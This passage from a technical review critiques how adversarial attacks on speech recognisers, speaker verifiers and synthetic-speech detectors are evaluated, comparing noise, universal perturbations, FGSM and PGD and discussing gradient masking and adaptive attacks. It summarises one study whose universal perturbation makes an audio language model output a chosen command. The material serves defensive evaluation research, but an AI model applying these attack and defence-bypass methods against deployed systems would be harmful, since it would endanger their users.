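Each baseline has a stated purpose. White noise tests whether loudness alone causes errors. The UAP shows what an attacker can do without any information about the recording. PGD, which has access to the whole recording, is meant to be an upper bound for attacks that use only gradients. Other baselines use the opening sound without the text, or replace the predicted words with the victim's own transcript of the window.

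The researchers had to adapt the older attacks for this comparison. Earlier audio UAPs targeted different recognisers or classifiers, so the researchers computed a new one for Wav2Vec 2.0. They dropped the greedy algorithm and raised the average transcription loss directly, in ten passes over about 28,500 training recordings. They rescale the resulting three-second signal for every recording to keep the SNR at 20 dB. Their PGD takes 40 steps under an L2 bound and follows the gradient itself, not its sign, so it is not an iterated form of FGSM.

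The table gives the word error rates for the test where the new attack did best, and simple averages of the published rates over all 12 tests.

| Attack | What it uses | One-second opening, no delay | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.05% | 2.0% |
| UAP | Nothing from this recording | 17.37% | 13.3% |
| Earlier live attack, rebuilt | Opening sound | 12.23% | 5.8% |
| New generator without text | Opening sound | 15.15% | 15.6% |
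| Semantic Gambit | Opening sound, its transcript and predicted words | 35.63% | 21.4% |
| Same, with the victim's transcript of the window | Opening sound, its transcript and the words in the window | 23.53% | 17.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps | Whole recording and correct transcript | 17.01% | 13.5% |

White noise changed the error rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so loudness alone explains almost nothing at this SNR.

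Including the UAP makes the main result look less impressive. Xie and colleagues describe their best word error rate as three times that of the leading live attack, and the figures of 35.63% and 12.23% support this. But the UAP did better than the rebuilt live attack in all 12 tests, and the best result is only about twice the UAP's. Comparing the new attack only with its closest predecessor would not have shown this smaller margin.

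Comparison with the UAP also shows that the attacker gained little from hearing the opening. The new generator without text averaged 15.6%, only 2.3 points above the UAP, and did worse than the UAP in three tests. Adding the text raised the average by 5.8 points. That gain may not come from knowing what the speaker will say, because predicted words worked better than the actual transcript in nine of the 12 tests. Xie and colleagues conclude that the text helps even when the prediction is wrong. They used one fixed random seed for training, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

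The 40 steps of PGD evidently failed to find the strongest perturbations, so its results are not an upper limit on attack strength. PGD's average was almost the same as the UAP's, and the UAP beat it in three tests. An attacker who knows the whole recording could also use the UAP, so the best possible attack is at least as strong as the UAP.

PGD also used less computation than the UAP. It used 40 gradients per recording, or at most 74,000 on the largest test set of 1,850 recordings. Computing the UAP took about 285,000 gradients, if each training recording contributed one gradient per pass. At 40 gradients per recording, PGD would reach that total only after about 7,100 recordings.

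Xie and colleagues did not run FGSM and do not explain why. FGSM would have needed the whole recording, as PGD does, so it would not have been a realistic live attack.

### What does each comparison isolate?

Baselines are most useful when each differs from the next in only one way. The table below lists the main pairs, assuming the same model and loudness.

| Pair | What the difference measures |
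|---|---|
| Random noise and a UAP | The effect of computing the noise against a model |
| FGSM and BIM | The effect of recomputing the gradient after each small step |
| UAP from many steps and BIM or PGD | The effect of fitting the perturbation to the recording |
| FGSM and a UAP from many steps | Two effects at once |

FGSM and an ordinary UAP are poorly matched because they differ in two ways. FGSM uses the recording it attacks but takes only one step, while the UAP is computed over many steps without using that recording. If the UAP performs better, the extra steps may have mattered more than access to the recording, and if FGSM performs better, the reverse may be true. A one-step UAP, computed from the average gradient of many recordings, would be a better match for FGSM.

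BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack, and a test by Villalba and colleagues supports this. They trained a network to recognise which attack had produced a recording. In the speaker classification test, it correctly labelled 94.3% of FGSM recordings and 82.4% of BIM recordings. It mistook 10.9% of the BIM recordings for PGD, but only 2.6% for FGSM.

Running both BIM and PGD therefore probably adds little, whereas FGSM gives a real contrast with either. (The network had an easy task with FGSM, since a perturbation that is +ε or −ε at every sample is unlike most other noise.)

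*Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* (Yao, Luo and Zhang, 2023) used such a series to test whether a new attack transfers better between models. It compares the new attack with FGSM, BIM and three variants of BIM. All had a perturbation bound of 40, evidently in 16-bit values, which is about 0.0012 on the scale from −1 to 1. The iterated attacks took ten steps.

Their attack is a modified form of BIM. At each step, it makes 20 copies of the recording, adds random noise to each, randomly changes the strength of each copy's frequencies, and averages the 20 gradients. The aim is to find a perturbation that does not depend on small details of one model. BIM is the right control because it is the same attack without the random changes.

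Yao and colleagues computed perturbations on an ECAPA model and tried to reverse its decisions, and those of a second model, ResNetSE34L, on 500 genuine and 500 impostor trials. The table gives equal error rates for four of the attacks. The rates can exceed 50% because the attacks make genuine speakers look like impostors and vice versa.

| Attack | Gradients per recording | Error on ECAPA | Error on ResNetSE34L | SNR |
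|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 62.0% | 19.8% | 30.1 dB |
| BIM | 10 | 98.0% | 32.0% | 36.3 dB |
| BIM with momentum | 10 | 97.4% | 40.2% | 32.5 dB |
| New attack | 200 | 97.8% | 58.8% | 33.4 dB |

On ECAPA, going from one step to ten raised the error rate by 36 points and made the perturbation about 6 dB quieter. This left the other two attacks no room to improve on BIM, so the ECAPA results cannot show whether momentum or the random changes help. Differences do appear in the transfer results, where momentum added 8.2 points to BIM's error rate on ResNetSE34L and the new attack added 26.8.

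Comparing the new attack with BIM does not fully isolate the effect of the random changes, because the new attack also uses 20 times as many gradients and its perturbation is about 3 dB louder. Loudness does not explain the new attack's advantage in the speaker identification tests, where Yao and colleagues brought the average SNR to about 33.5 dB for every attack. In those tests, the new attack made ResNetSE34L name the chosen speaker in 27.7% of closed-set attempts, compared with 8.2% for BIM and 0.6% for FGSM.

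FGSM adds little to this comparison. In the same closed-set test on ECAPA, it made the model identify the chosen speaker 4.7% of the time, while BIM did so every time. A new attack could beat FGSM by a wide margin just by taking more steps, so only a comparison with BIM shows whether the new idea helps.

### Baselines chosen for another purpose

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, a recent paper on attacking an audio language model, first compares its universal perturbation with random noise and uses neither FGSM nor an earlier UAP for comparison. The researchers drew five random signals within the same bound as the attack and added each one to the test recordings. With this noise, the model never output the target sentence.

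Comparing a targeted attack with random noise rules out chance, but noise is unlikely to make a model output exactly "Unlock the door". Random noise is a more demanding control for an untargeted attack, where it can succeed by drowning out a few words.

The second baseline computed gradients through the whole model, including the language model, whereas the new attack used only the part that encodes sound. Over 1,000 steps, the baseline took 7 minutes 28 seconds and 15.51 GB of memory, compared with 2 minutes 2 seconds and 7.81 GB for the new attack. The comparison does not include the baseline's success rate, so it doesn't show how much success the attacker gives up to save time and memory.

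The researchers argue that earlier universal attacks targeted labels or transcripts rather than control over open-ended text. That may be why they did not run any of those attacks, though they do not say so.

In *DUAP*, by contrast, Sun and colleagues compared their perturbation only with four earlier universal attacks. Two of these targeted speech recognition and two targeted speaker recognition, and the team tested all four on both tasks. The two speaker attacks garbled at most 7.3% of transcripts on any recogniser, which supports their claim that an attack on one task does not automatically work on the other. But they included no attack computed separately for each recording, so the results do not show how much less successful an attack is when it uses one perturbation for every recording.

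### Reason or habit?

Researchers rarely say they run FGSM because it is simple and needs little computation, though these are good reasons to use it. Joshi and colleagues describe FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack as common in the literature, and Yao and colleagues call their five comparison attacks representative. Neither group says it included FGSM to show what an attacker can do with little effort. The reasons for using UAPs are usually more specific, because an attacker who cannot wait for the recording has few alternatives.

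Recent studies follow the same division. The 2025 and 2026 studies by Uddin and colleagues, Park and Kim, and Bhattacharya and colleagues all ran FGSM alongside iterated attacks that, like FGSM, are tailored to each recording. Studies that introduce new attacks on live speech, audio language models and voice control systems instead compare them with noise, universal perturbations or both.

A familiar baseline should also connect a new result to older ones. Audio researchers have tested FGSM since at least 2017 and universal perturbations since 2019, so there are many earlier results. The numbers are comparable only if the model, recordings, bound and definition of success also match, and Papernot and colleagues say the software version should match too. The UAP in *Hearing the Unspoken* has the same name and basic idea as the one Neekhara and colleagues computed in 2019, but the algorithm,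 length, victim model and loudness limit are different. It is a useful reference for the other attacks in the same study, but it provides almost no evidence about whether speech recognisers have become easier or harder to fool since 2019.

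## When does a comparison with them mislead?

A comparison between attacks misleads when the attacks differ in something besides the method, most often in how loud the perturbation is. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors*, the unreviewed preprint of June 2026, is a clear example. In its tests, FGSM never fooled the detector that supplied its gradient, but it caused average error rates of 75% to 100% on three other detectors. The preprint has several common faults, but it reports enough measurements for a reader to find them.

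### Four attacks on detectors of synthetic speech

The researchers generated speech with four vocoders, networks that turn a compact description of speech into a waveform. All the speech came from LJSpeech, a collection of about 13,100 recorded sentences. They computed FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack as universal perturbations, using speech from one vocoder, HiFi-GAN, and gradients from one detector, AASIST. They then added each fixed perturbation to speech from all four vocoders.

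AASIST classifies a voice as real or fake. The other three detectors, a ResNet, a light convolutional network (LCNN) and a recurrent network (BiLSTM), identify the vocoder that produced the speech. The ResNet and LCNN use different kinds of cepstral features.

Each attack has two versions. The waveform version changes the samples, with a listed bound of 0.003 or 0.006. The spectrogram version changes the magnitudes by up to 3% or 5% of a reference spectrum and keeps the original phases. The table gives average error rates over the four vocoders, along with the SNR and the word error rate of the Whisper speech recogniser.

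| Version | Attack | AASIST | ResNet | LCNN | BiLSTM | SNR | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 5.5% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% | – | 4.0% |
| Waveform | FGSM | 0% | 75.3% | 100% | 74.8% | 3.3 dB | 17.5% |
| | BIM | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 74.5% | 6.6 dB | 12.8% |
| | PGD | 34.5% | 98.0% | 100% | 35.5% | 33.3 dB | 4.0% |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 83.6% | 100% | 100% | 77.4% | 24.3 dB | 4.1% |
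| Spectrogram | FGSM | 6.4% | 3.3% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 42.1 dB | 3.9% |
| | BIM | 6.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.7% | 46.7 dB | 4.0% |
| | PGD | 39.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 0% | 11.2 dB | 5.2% |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 6.2% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 49.8 dB | 4.0% |

The preprint measures attack success differently for AASIST than for the other detectors, which complicates its conclusion that success on the source detector does not predict transfer. It gives waveform FGSM as the clearest example. An attack on AASIST succeeds only if the detector classifies fake speech as real, whereas an attack on the others succeeds if they name any wrong vocoder. A perturbation that badly damages the speech can therefore fail against AASIST, because the speech is confidently classified as fake, yet succeed against a detector that has to name the vocoder.

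Something like this seems to have happened with the detector AASIST. It mistook 5.5% of the fake recordings for real ones without an attack and none after FGSM, so the perturbation corrected the detector's existing mistakes.

### Fooled, or given damaged sound?

At an SNR of 3.3 dB, the speech has only about twice the power of the perturbation. Whisper got about one word in 25 wrong on the clean speech and more than one in six after FGSM. None of the attacks targeted Whisper, so general damage to the sound probably caused its errors. According to the preprint, FGSM and BIM may succeed partly because of this damage.

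The results for individual vocoders suggest that two of the detectors had stopped telling them apart. These are the error rates after waveform FGSM:

| Detector | HiFi-GAN | Fullband MelGAN | StyleMelGAN | Parallel WaveGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |
| LCNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BiLSTM | 100% | 0.4% | 98.6% | 100% |

The ResNet would produce this pattern if it labeled almost every recording "StyleMelGAN", and the BiLSTM would if it labeled almost every recording "Fullband MelGAN". A detector that gives every recording the same one of the four labels is wrong 75% of the time on average, close to the 75.3% and 74.8% in the first table. The LCNN was wrong about all four vocoders, so it cannot have labeled every recording as one of them, but it may have given them all some other label. Counting how often each detector gave each label would show whether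 this happened.

Getting the same answer for every recording does not prove that noise was the cause, because universal perturbations for images also push most inputs towards a few labels. The quieter attacks show that detectors can fail without heavy damage to the audio. PGD had an SNR of 33.3 dB and left Whisper's error rate almost unchanged, yet the ResNet was wrong on 98% of recordings and the LCNN on all of them. Either the perturbation computed on AASIST transfers to these detectors, or the detectors fail under any faint hiss because they rely on faint traces that the vocoders leave. Testing them with random noise at 33 dB would distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

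Earlier work makes the second explanation plausible. *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy* (2016) found that ordinary background noise made synthetic speech much harder to detect, with white noise doing the most harm. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) added faint white noise, at an SNR of 40 dB, to the beginning and end of fake speech. This raised the error rates for text-to-speech fakes, and AASIST was the most vulnerable of the detectors tested. Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, reports that a detector that accurately identifies the source of clean speech may not do so after ordinary audio compression.

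Some such detectors are less fragile. *Lightweight Detection and Model Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Residual Statistical Fingerprints* (2024) describes a method that still had an AUC of 0.89 in background noise at about 10 dB, also on speech based on LJSpeech. In the preprint, the spectrogram version of PGD was far louder than the waveform version, but the LCNN was wrong on only 3.8% of the spectrogram version's recordings and the BiLSTM on none. These two detectors can evidently withstand some loud changes, although changing the magnitudes differs from adding hiss. It remains unclear whether the waveform attacks fooled the three detectors or only disturbed them.

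The evidence on AASIST is better because FGSM happens to serve as a rough noise control. FGSM was the loudest waveform attack but never made AASIST accept a fake, so loudness alone cannot explain why the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 83.6% of the time at 24.3 dB, with almost no effect on Whisper. This is the preprint's most convincing result, and it concerns the detector the researchers attacked directly.

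### Equal bounds and unequal noise

An optimised attack may succeed less often than FGSM at the same ε only because its perturbation is quieter. FGSM uses the full amplitude that ε allows, while an optimised attack can use less.

The differences in loudness in the preprint are too large for this explanation. BIM and PGD have the same listed settings and differ only in PGD's random start, yet on waveforms the BIM perturbation was 27 dB louder, or about 22 times the amplitude. Using the larger bound for BIM and the smaller one for PGD would account for only 6 dB of that difference.

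The FGSM figure is also hard to reconcile with the listed bounds. With ε = 0.006, an SNR of 3.3 dB implies a very quiet speech level of about 0.009. PGD's perturbation level would then be about 0.0002, which is smaller than one of its 0.0003 steps. If the speech level were 0.05, PGD's level would be a plausible 0.001, but FGSM's would be 0.034, almost six times the larger bound.

In the spectrogram versions the order is reversed, and PGD is 31 dB louder than FGSM, although FGSM should already be at the limit. Converting a spectrogram back into sound can cancel part of a perturbation, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

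The SNR measurements look consistent. For every waveform attack, StyleMelGAN speech has an SNR 1.1 to 1.2 dB higher than HiFi-GAN speech, as it should if the researchers added the same fixed signal to slightly louder recordings. It is therefore more likely that some attacks did not run at the listed settings than that the SNRs were measured wrongly. Either way, the preprint cannot show which of the four methods is strongest, because PGD's 34.5% and BIM's 100% on AASIST come from perturbations of very different loudness.

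The remedy is to choose an SNR first and derive the bound for each recording from it. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, do this for speech recognition with

ε = √(P / 10^(27/10)),

where P is the average power of the recording and 27 is the chosen SNR in decibels. For speech with a level of 0.05, ε is about 0.0022. This only guarantees that no perturbation is louder than 27 dB allows.

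For an exact match, the researcher rescales the perturbation. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) gives the formula

δ = ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−s/20) · δ_raw / ‖δ_raw‖₂,

where s is the target SNR and δ_raw the perturbation before scaling. For Gaussian noise, however, it only turns down noise that is too loud and never turns up noise that is too quiet. Gaussian noise that starts out below the target therefore stays below it, and a comparison with a louder attack would understate how much harm noise can do.

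A comparison can mislead when an intermittent signal is set against continuous noise. If only their peaks are matched, the noise has more total energy. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) compares an intermittent signal with Gaussian noise, recorded noise and an optimised attack, and includes the silent intervals when it scales the signal.

Enforcing the SNR while computing the perturbation is better than rescaling the perturbation afterwards, because the best perturbation at 10 dB is not necessarily a louder copy of the best one at 30 dB. With a UAP, an attacker who has not heard the recording also does not know its level. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie and colleagues estimated the level of live speech from the preceding three seconds, and the resulting SNR was off by 1.3 dB at the median and 3.4 dB at the 90th percentile. Matching the SNR exactly therefore gives the universal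 attack a small advantage it would not have in practice.

Two perturbations with the same SNR can sound different. Nafez and colleagues describe their perturbation as a steady hiss that listeners may notice in the pauses between words. Its average PESQ score was 3.0 at 27 dB. A comparison should therefore include a listening test or at least a perceptual score.

### How to run a noise control

For a random-noise control, the researcher adds noise to the same recordings at the same SNR and reports the average error rate over several random draws.

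*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends a more demanding version of the random-noise comparison, with at least 10,000 random choices for each input. The purpose there is to check whether random search can find an adversarial perturbation that the gradient attack missed, which would mean the gradient attack is not working properly. The worst of 10,000 draws is itself the result of an attack, so it would overstate the harm that ordinary noise does.

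The random-noise control also helps when the attacker wants something other than a wrong label. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026) tests a model that predicts how good speech sounds. One of its attacks is designed to make the sound worse while keeping the predicted score high. Random noise lowered both the predicted score and a separate quality measure (PESQ), as it should, so the attack exposes a weakness that noise alone does not.

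White noise is a weak control for a UAP whose energy lies mostly in the frequencies of speech. Playing the UAP backwards would be a stricter control, because it keeps the level and overall frequency content but destroys the waveform shape that the attacker computed. If the reversed signal works nearly as well, the computation has added little.

### When a strong attack is run badly

A new attack looks better if the researcher runs the attacks it is compared with on poor settings. Bhattacharya and colleagues, for example, gave projected gradient descent (PGD) a step as large as the whole perturbation bound. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and a larger bound should always raise the success rate. If doubling the number of steps also raises it, the attack stopped too soon.

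*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) shows how useful the first check can be. In the published evaluation of the Sabre defence, the model was more accurate against 100 steps of PGD than against one step of FGSM. The evaluation also had no random-noise test.

These checks assume that the attacker computes and tests the perturbation on the same model. Extra steps may help less on another model, because they can fit the perturbation to details of the first. Nafez and colleagues computed attacks on public speech recognisers and tested them on versions they had fine-tuned to resist such attacks. Their own version of PGD takes 50 steps, uses momentum, and halves the step size when the loss has not improved for ten steps. On Portuguese speech, it caused word error rates of 21.7%, 32.7% and 23.1% on three recognisers, compared with 25.3%, 32.6% and 23.5% for PGD with 1,000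 steps. The shorter attack was weaker on the first recogniser and about equal on the other two, though Nafez and colleagues report that it was stronger in most of their tests.

A method can also be weak because researchers have applied it to a task it was not designed for. The preprint's Carlini-Wagner attack has a required margin of zero, so the loss stops rewarding further change as soon as AASIST favours "real" by any amount. That is enough for a per-recording attack, but a universal perturbation needs some margin, like the one Abdoli and colleagues set, to work on new recordings. The preprint's FGSM is likewise the one-step universal version, so its 0% on AASIST is little evidence about ordinary FGSM.

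Some attacks have no exact counterpart in audio. AutoAttack is a bundle of four attacks on classifiers, and two of them need class scores or a decision boundary, which a recogniser that outputs a sentence does not have. Nafez and colleagues therefore kept only a form of PGD and a random search. They also replaced the margin in the Carlini-Wagner attack with a transcription loss. They describe these changes, which are sensible, but the "AutoAttack" results in their table are not comparable with those for images.

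A new transfer attack should be compared with an existing attack designed to transfer. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) tests attacks on detectors of synthetic singing, including several image attacks adapted to waveforms under the same perturbation limit. In one set of eight results, plain PGD scored between 20% and 71%, while DI-FGSM, an iterated attack that randomly transforms the input at each step, scored between 76% and 93%. A new attack could therefore beat PGD and still transfer less well than DI-FGSM.

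### Existing errors and unequal knowledge

An attack's success rate can include errors that the detector also makes on clean recordings, as in the preprint's spectrogram results. FGSM, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack have success rates of 6.0% to 6.4% on AASIST, but the detector already made errors on 5.5% of the clean recordings, so these attacks achieved almost nothing. Even the difference of less than one percentage point is uncertain, because the figures appear to come from test sets of different sizes. Many are whole percentages, which would fit 100 recordings, while a rate of 99.99% requires several thousand.

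Subtracting the clean error from the success rate is only a rough correction. For waveform FGSM it would give −5.5%, because that attack turned wrong answers into right ones. If an attack corrected 5% of the answers and spoiled another 5%, the subtraction would show no effect. It is better to attack only the recordings that the model originally got right and count how many it then gets wrong.

A comparison also misleads when it ranks a per-recording attack against a universal one as if both attackers knew the same things. A paper can avoid this by stating for each attack whether the attacker has heard all, some or none of the recording, as Xie and colleagues do, and by ranking attacks only within each of these three groups.

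The preprint avoids this fault because all four of its attacks are universal. But the attacks' names could mislead readers, because FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner usually refer to per-recording attacks. Uddin and colleagues used FGSM and PGD in this usual sense on detectors of synthetic speech. Placing their results beside the preprint's would compare attackers with very different knowledge.

### Is a weak baseline ever good enough?

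Weak baselines can be justified. A comparison with FGSM doesn't mislead readers if the researcher labels it a weak baseline and also runs a strong attack. If FGSM already defeats a model, a stronger attack isn't necessary to show that the model is vulnerable. Random noise is indispensable as a baseline because it is even weaker than FGSM.

Carlini and colleagues largely accept this. They say FGSM can be part of an evaluation but should never be the only attack, because its inventors meant it to demonstrate that networks are nearly linear, not to measure robustness. (Goodfellow, who proposed FGSM, co-wrote the guide.) They also warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item on it.

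This argument justifies including FGSM, but not basing the main claim on it. The label "ceiling" also has to be accurate. Xie and colleagues used PGD as a ceiling, but even their UAP sometimes beat it. A better estimate of the ceiling is the share of recordings that at least one of the attacks fools, which Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting.

### A report that avoids these faults

This example and its numbers are invented. A keyword classifier recognises 35 spoken commands. Without an attack, it misclassifies 80 of 2,000 test recordings (4.0%). Attacks are then tested only on the 1,920 recordings it classified correctly.

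Every perturbation has an SNR of 30 dB. For FGSM, the researcher divides the recording's level by 31.6 to get ε, so ε is 0.0016 for speech with a level of 0.05. PGD rescales its perturbation to 30 dB after every step. The researcher computes the UAP over many steps on separate training recordings and rescales it for each test recording.

| Test (invented numbers) | What the attacker uses | New errors | Success rate |
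|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, average of 20 draws | Level of the recording | 38 | 2.0% |
| UAP played backwards | Level of the recording | 58 | 3.0% |
| UAP | Model, training recordings, level of the recording | 1,152 | 60.0% |
| FGSM | Model and whole recording, one gradient | 480 | 25.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps, five random starts | Model and whole recording | 1,824 | 95.0% |

The researcher tried several step sizes for PGD and kept the best. Doubling the number of steps raised the success rate only to 95.3%, so the attack had nearly converged.

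Random noise and the reversed UAP cause few errors at the same SNR, so a reader may conclude that noise alone explains very little of the UAP's effect. A single gradient step fools the classifier on a quarter of the recordings, and repeated steps fool it on at least 95%. A better attack might fool it on the rest too.

The UAP fools the classifier on 60% of recordings, though it uses only the level of each one. If the UAP is as well optimised as PGD, the 35-point gap between them estimates how much an attacker gains by fitting the perturbation to each recording. The UAP also beats FGSM, but FGSM takes only one step, so this does not mean that knowing the recording is useless.

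The table doesn't cover other classifiers, other noise levels or sound played through a loudspeaker. Repeating the tests at 20 and 40 dB would show whether the ranking of the attacks depends on loudness, and a listening test would show whether people notice the noise at 30 dB.

Suppose a new attack succeeds 70% of the time at the same SNR. If it needs the whole recording, it is much weaker than PGD, and its 45-point lead over FGSM matters only if it is also much faster than PGD. If it needs only the level of the recording, it is a real improvement over the UAP, which it beats by ten points.

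## What does it show when a defence stops them?

A defence that stops both FGSM and a universal perturbation can still fail almost completely against a stronger attack. In 2021, Joshi and colleagues tested such a defence on a system that identifies 40 speakers. The defence passes each recording through a vocoder, which rebuilds the waveform from a mel spectrogram and should remove the perturbation. With this defence, the system identified the speaker correctly in 93.6% of recordings under FGSM at ε = 0.01 and 99.8% under universal perturbations, but in only 0.8% under iterated FGSM at the same ε.

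The table gives the system's accuracy with several defences. The universal perturbations came from a different model, SincNet.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | Iterated FGSM, ε = 0.01 | Carlini-Wagner | Transferred UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 100.0% |
| Training on PGD recordings | 70.9% | 55.8% | 39.2% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Training on FGSM recordings | 71.9% | 95.8% | 30.6% | 33.1% | 93.8% |
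| Random noise | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 98.7% |
| Vocoder, attacker approximates its gradient | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Vocoder, attacker has its exact gradient | 97.0% | 93.6% | 0.8% | 37.5% | 99.8% |
| Random noise, then vocoder, exact gradient | 95.8% | 94.4% | 86.7% | 92.8% | 97.4% |

(The two vocoder rows describe the same defence, so without an attack they should agree. Differences of two or three points mean little.)

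The undefended system also passes both tests. It kept all its accuracy under the transferred UAPs, so that test could not have shown an improvement from any defence. The FGSM results rank the defences misleadingly. Training on PGD recordings raises accuracy under iterated FGSM from zero to 39.2%, but it looks harmful under FGSM, where accuracy falls from 92.3% to 55.8%.

FGSM did badly against the undefended system because one step was not enough. The gradient itself was useful, since an attack that followed it for several steps fooled the system every time. A defence can also stop FGSM by making the gradient unreliable.

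### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient becomes uninformative while inputs that fool the model remain nearby. In the earlier linear example, an FGSM step of ε = 0.02 changed the input to (0.18, −0.08, 0.03, 0.32) and flipped the decision. Suppose a defender now rounds every input value to the nearest 0.01 before classification. Rounding makes the gradient zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged and fails. The changed input from the earlier example would still flip the decision, because its values are already multiples of 0.01 and rounding does not alter them.

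Rounding does not make the classifier any safer. The old adversarial input consists of multiples of 0.01, so rounding does not change it and it still flips the decision. An attacker can find this input by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding.

A nonzero gradient can also be misleading. If a defence adds new random noise to each input, the gradient changes every time it is computed, and any single gradient may point in a poor direction.

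The evaluation guide that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 lists several results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one. The iterated attack has more chances to find an error, so it has probably gone wrong.
- A larger bound does not raise the success rate. Every perturbation allowed under the smaller bound is also allowed under the larger one.
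- The attack still fails at a very large bound. With enough room, an attacker could erase the original signal altogether, so accuracy should fall at least to the level of guessing.
- An attack without gradients, or a perturbation computed on another model, beats the white-box attack. A white-box attacker could have used either.

The vocoder defence withstands very large perturbations when the attacker only approximates its gradient. The system kept 92.3% accuracy under iterated FGSM at ε = 0.2, where the perturbation can have four times the amplitude of speech with a level of 0.05.

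### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. The simplest kind computes the gradient through both the defence and the model. If the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the real defence on the forward pass and use the gradient of a similar, smoother function on the backward pass. The crudest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged, which is enough for the rounding example. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as attackers also do for room echoes.

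Whether a defence appears to work can depend on how well the attack approximates its gradient. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, the vocoder defence appeared to work almost perfectly against an attack using an approximate gradient but failed against one using the exact gradient. Running the approximate attack for more steps did not make up for the poor approximation, and accuracy stayed above 99% after 50 or 100 steps.

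Extra steps did lower accuracy when the system added random noise before the vocoder. In the main tests, which apparently used seven steps, accuracy under iterated FGSM with an approximate gradient was 94.8% at ε = 0.001 and 96.9% at ε = 0.01. With 50 or 100 steps, it fell to between 70% and 78%.

In their 2022 study of speaker recognition defences, Chen and colleagues compared 22 ways of transforming a recording or its features before recognition. They first attacked a ten-speaker system at ε = 0.002 without taking the transformations into account. All 22 transformations improved accuracy under FGSM, but accuracy was below 10% with 17 of them under ten steps of PGD. The table gives some examples.

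| Transformation | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 42.3% | 0% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9% | 59.8% | 0% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 48.0% | 0% |
| Speex speech compression | 93.8% | 71.8% | 7.2% |
| Rounding the samples | 86.8% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| Random noise | 89.2% | 82.9% | 77.8% |

FGSM recordings are easier to repair because they barely cross the decision boundary. On average, the highest-scoring wrong speaker led the true speaker by only 1.66 after FGSM, compared with 45.87 after ten steps of PGD. Almost any change to the sound can undo such a small lead. The PGD perturbation was also about 4 dB quieter, so a defence that stops FGSM may still fail against PGD.

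Rounding and random noise did best in those tests, but adaptive attacks got past both. The attacker ignored the rounding when computing the gradient and averaged over draws of the noise.

Speech compression at a constant bit rate resisted attacks that used the crude substitute gradient. Chen and colleagues found that compression changes the signal too much for the substitute to be accurate. They suggest that attackers need a better substitute, and do not conclude that compression is a sound defence. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed bound, could still fool the system by making its perturbation 18 to 20 dB louder.

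These results cast doubt on the random-noise row in the first table. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier study for not properly handling the randomness of added noise, and their description fits the work of Joshi and colleagues. However, the two defences differ because the 2021 study also trained its model on loud random noise, which may protect it in a way that adding noise to an ordinary model does not. An attack that averages over the noise would show how much of the 97.7% remains.

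### Adversarial training with FGSM

Adversarial training adds perturbed recordings, with their correct labels, to the training data. The researcher computes new perturbations as the model changes. This takes relatively little compute with FGSM, because each recording needs one gradient for the attack and one for the training step, compared with eleven in total for ten-step PGD.

A model trained with FGSM may learn to handle that attack and little else. When Joshi and colleagues trained a system with FGSM at ε = 0.01, it was more accurate on recordings attacked with FGSM (95.8%) than on clean ones (71.9%). At ε = 0.1 the difference was larger, 96.1% against 46.4%. They attribute this to overfitting.

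Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) described the same pattern for images in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. A model trained on many such inputs can learn to predict the label from the perturbation, in which case high accuracy under FGSM is almost no evidence of robustness.

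The speaker system trained at ε = 0.1 also shows a warning sign from the 2019 guide. Under iterated FGSM, its accuracy was 22.2% at ε = 0.01, 37.5% at ε = 0.1 and 42.2% at ε = 0.2. The attack became weaker as its bound grew, so it must have missed perturbations that cause errors at the larger bounds. The gradient may be masked, or the steps may be too coarse, since each was a fifth of the bound.

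Catastrophic overfitting is a more abrupt failure. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is Better than Free* that a network trained with FGSM could lose nearly all its accuracy under PGD within one pass through the training data, while its accuracy under FGSM stayed high. Ordinary FGSM starts at the clean input and moves every value by exactly ε, so the network trains only on perturbations of that size. It can learn to resist those while smaller ones still fool it.

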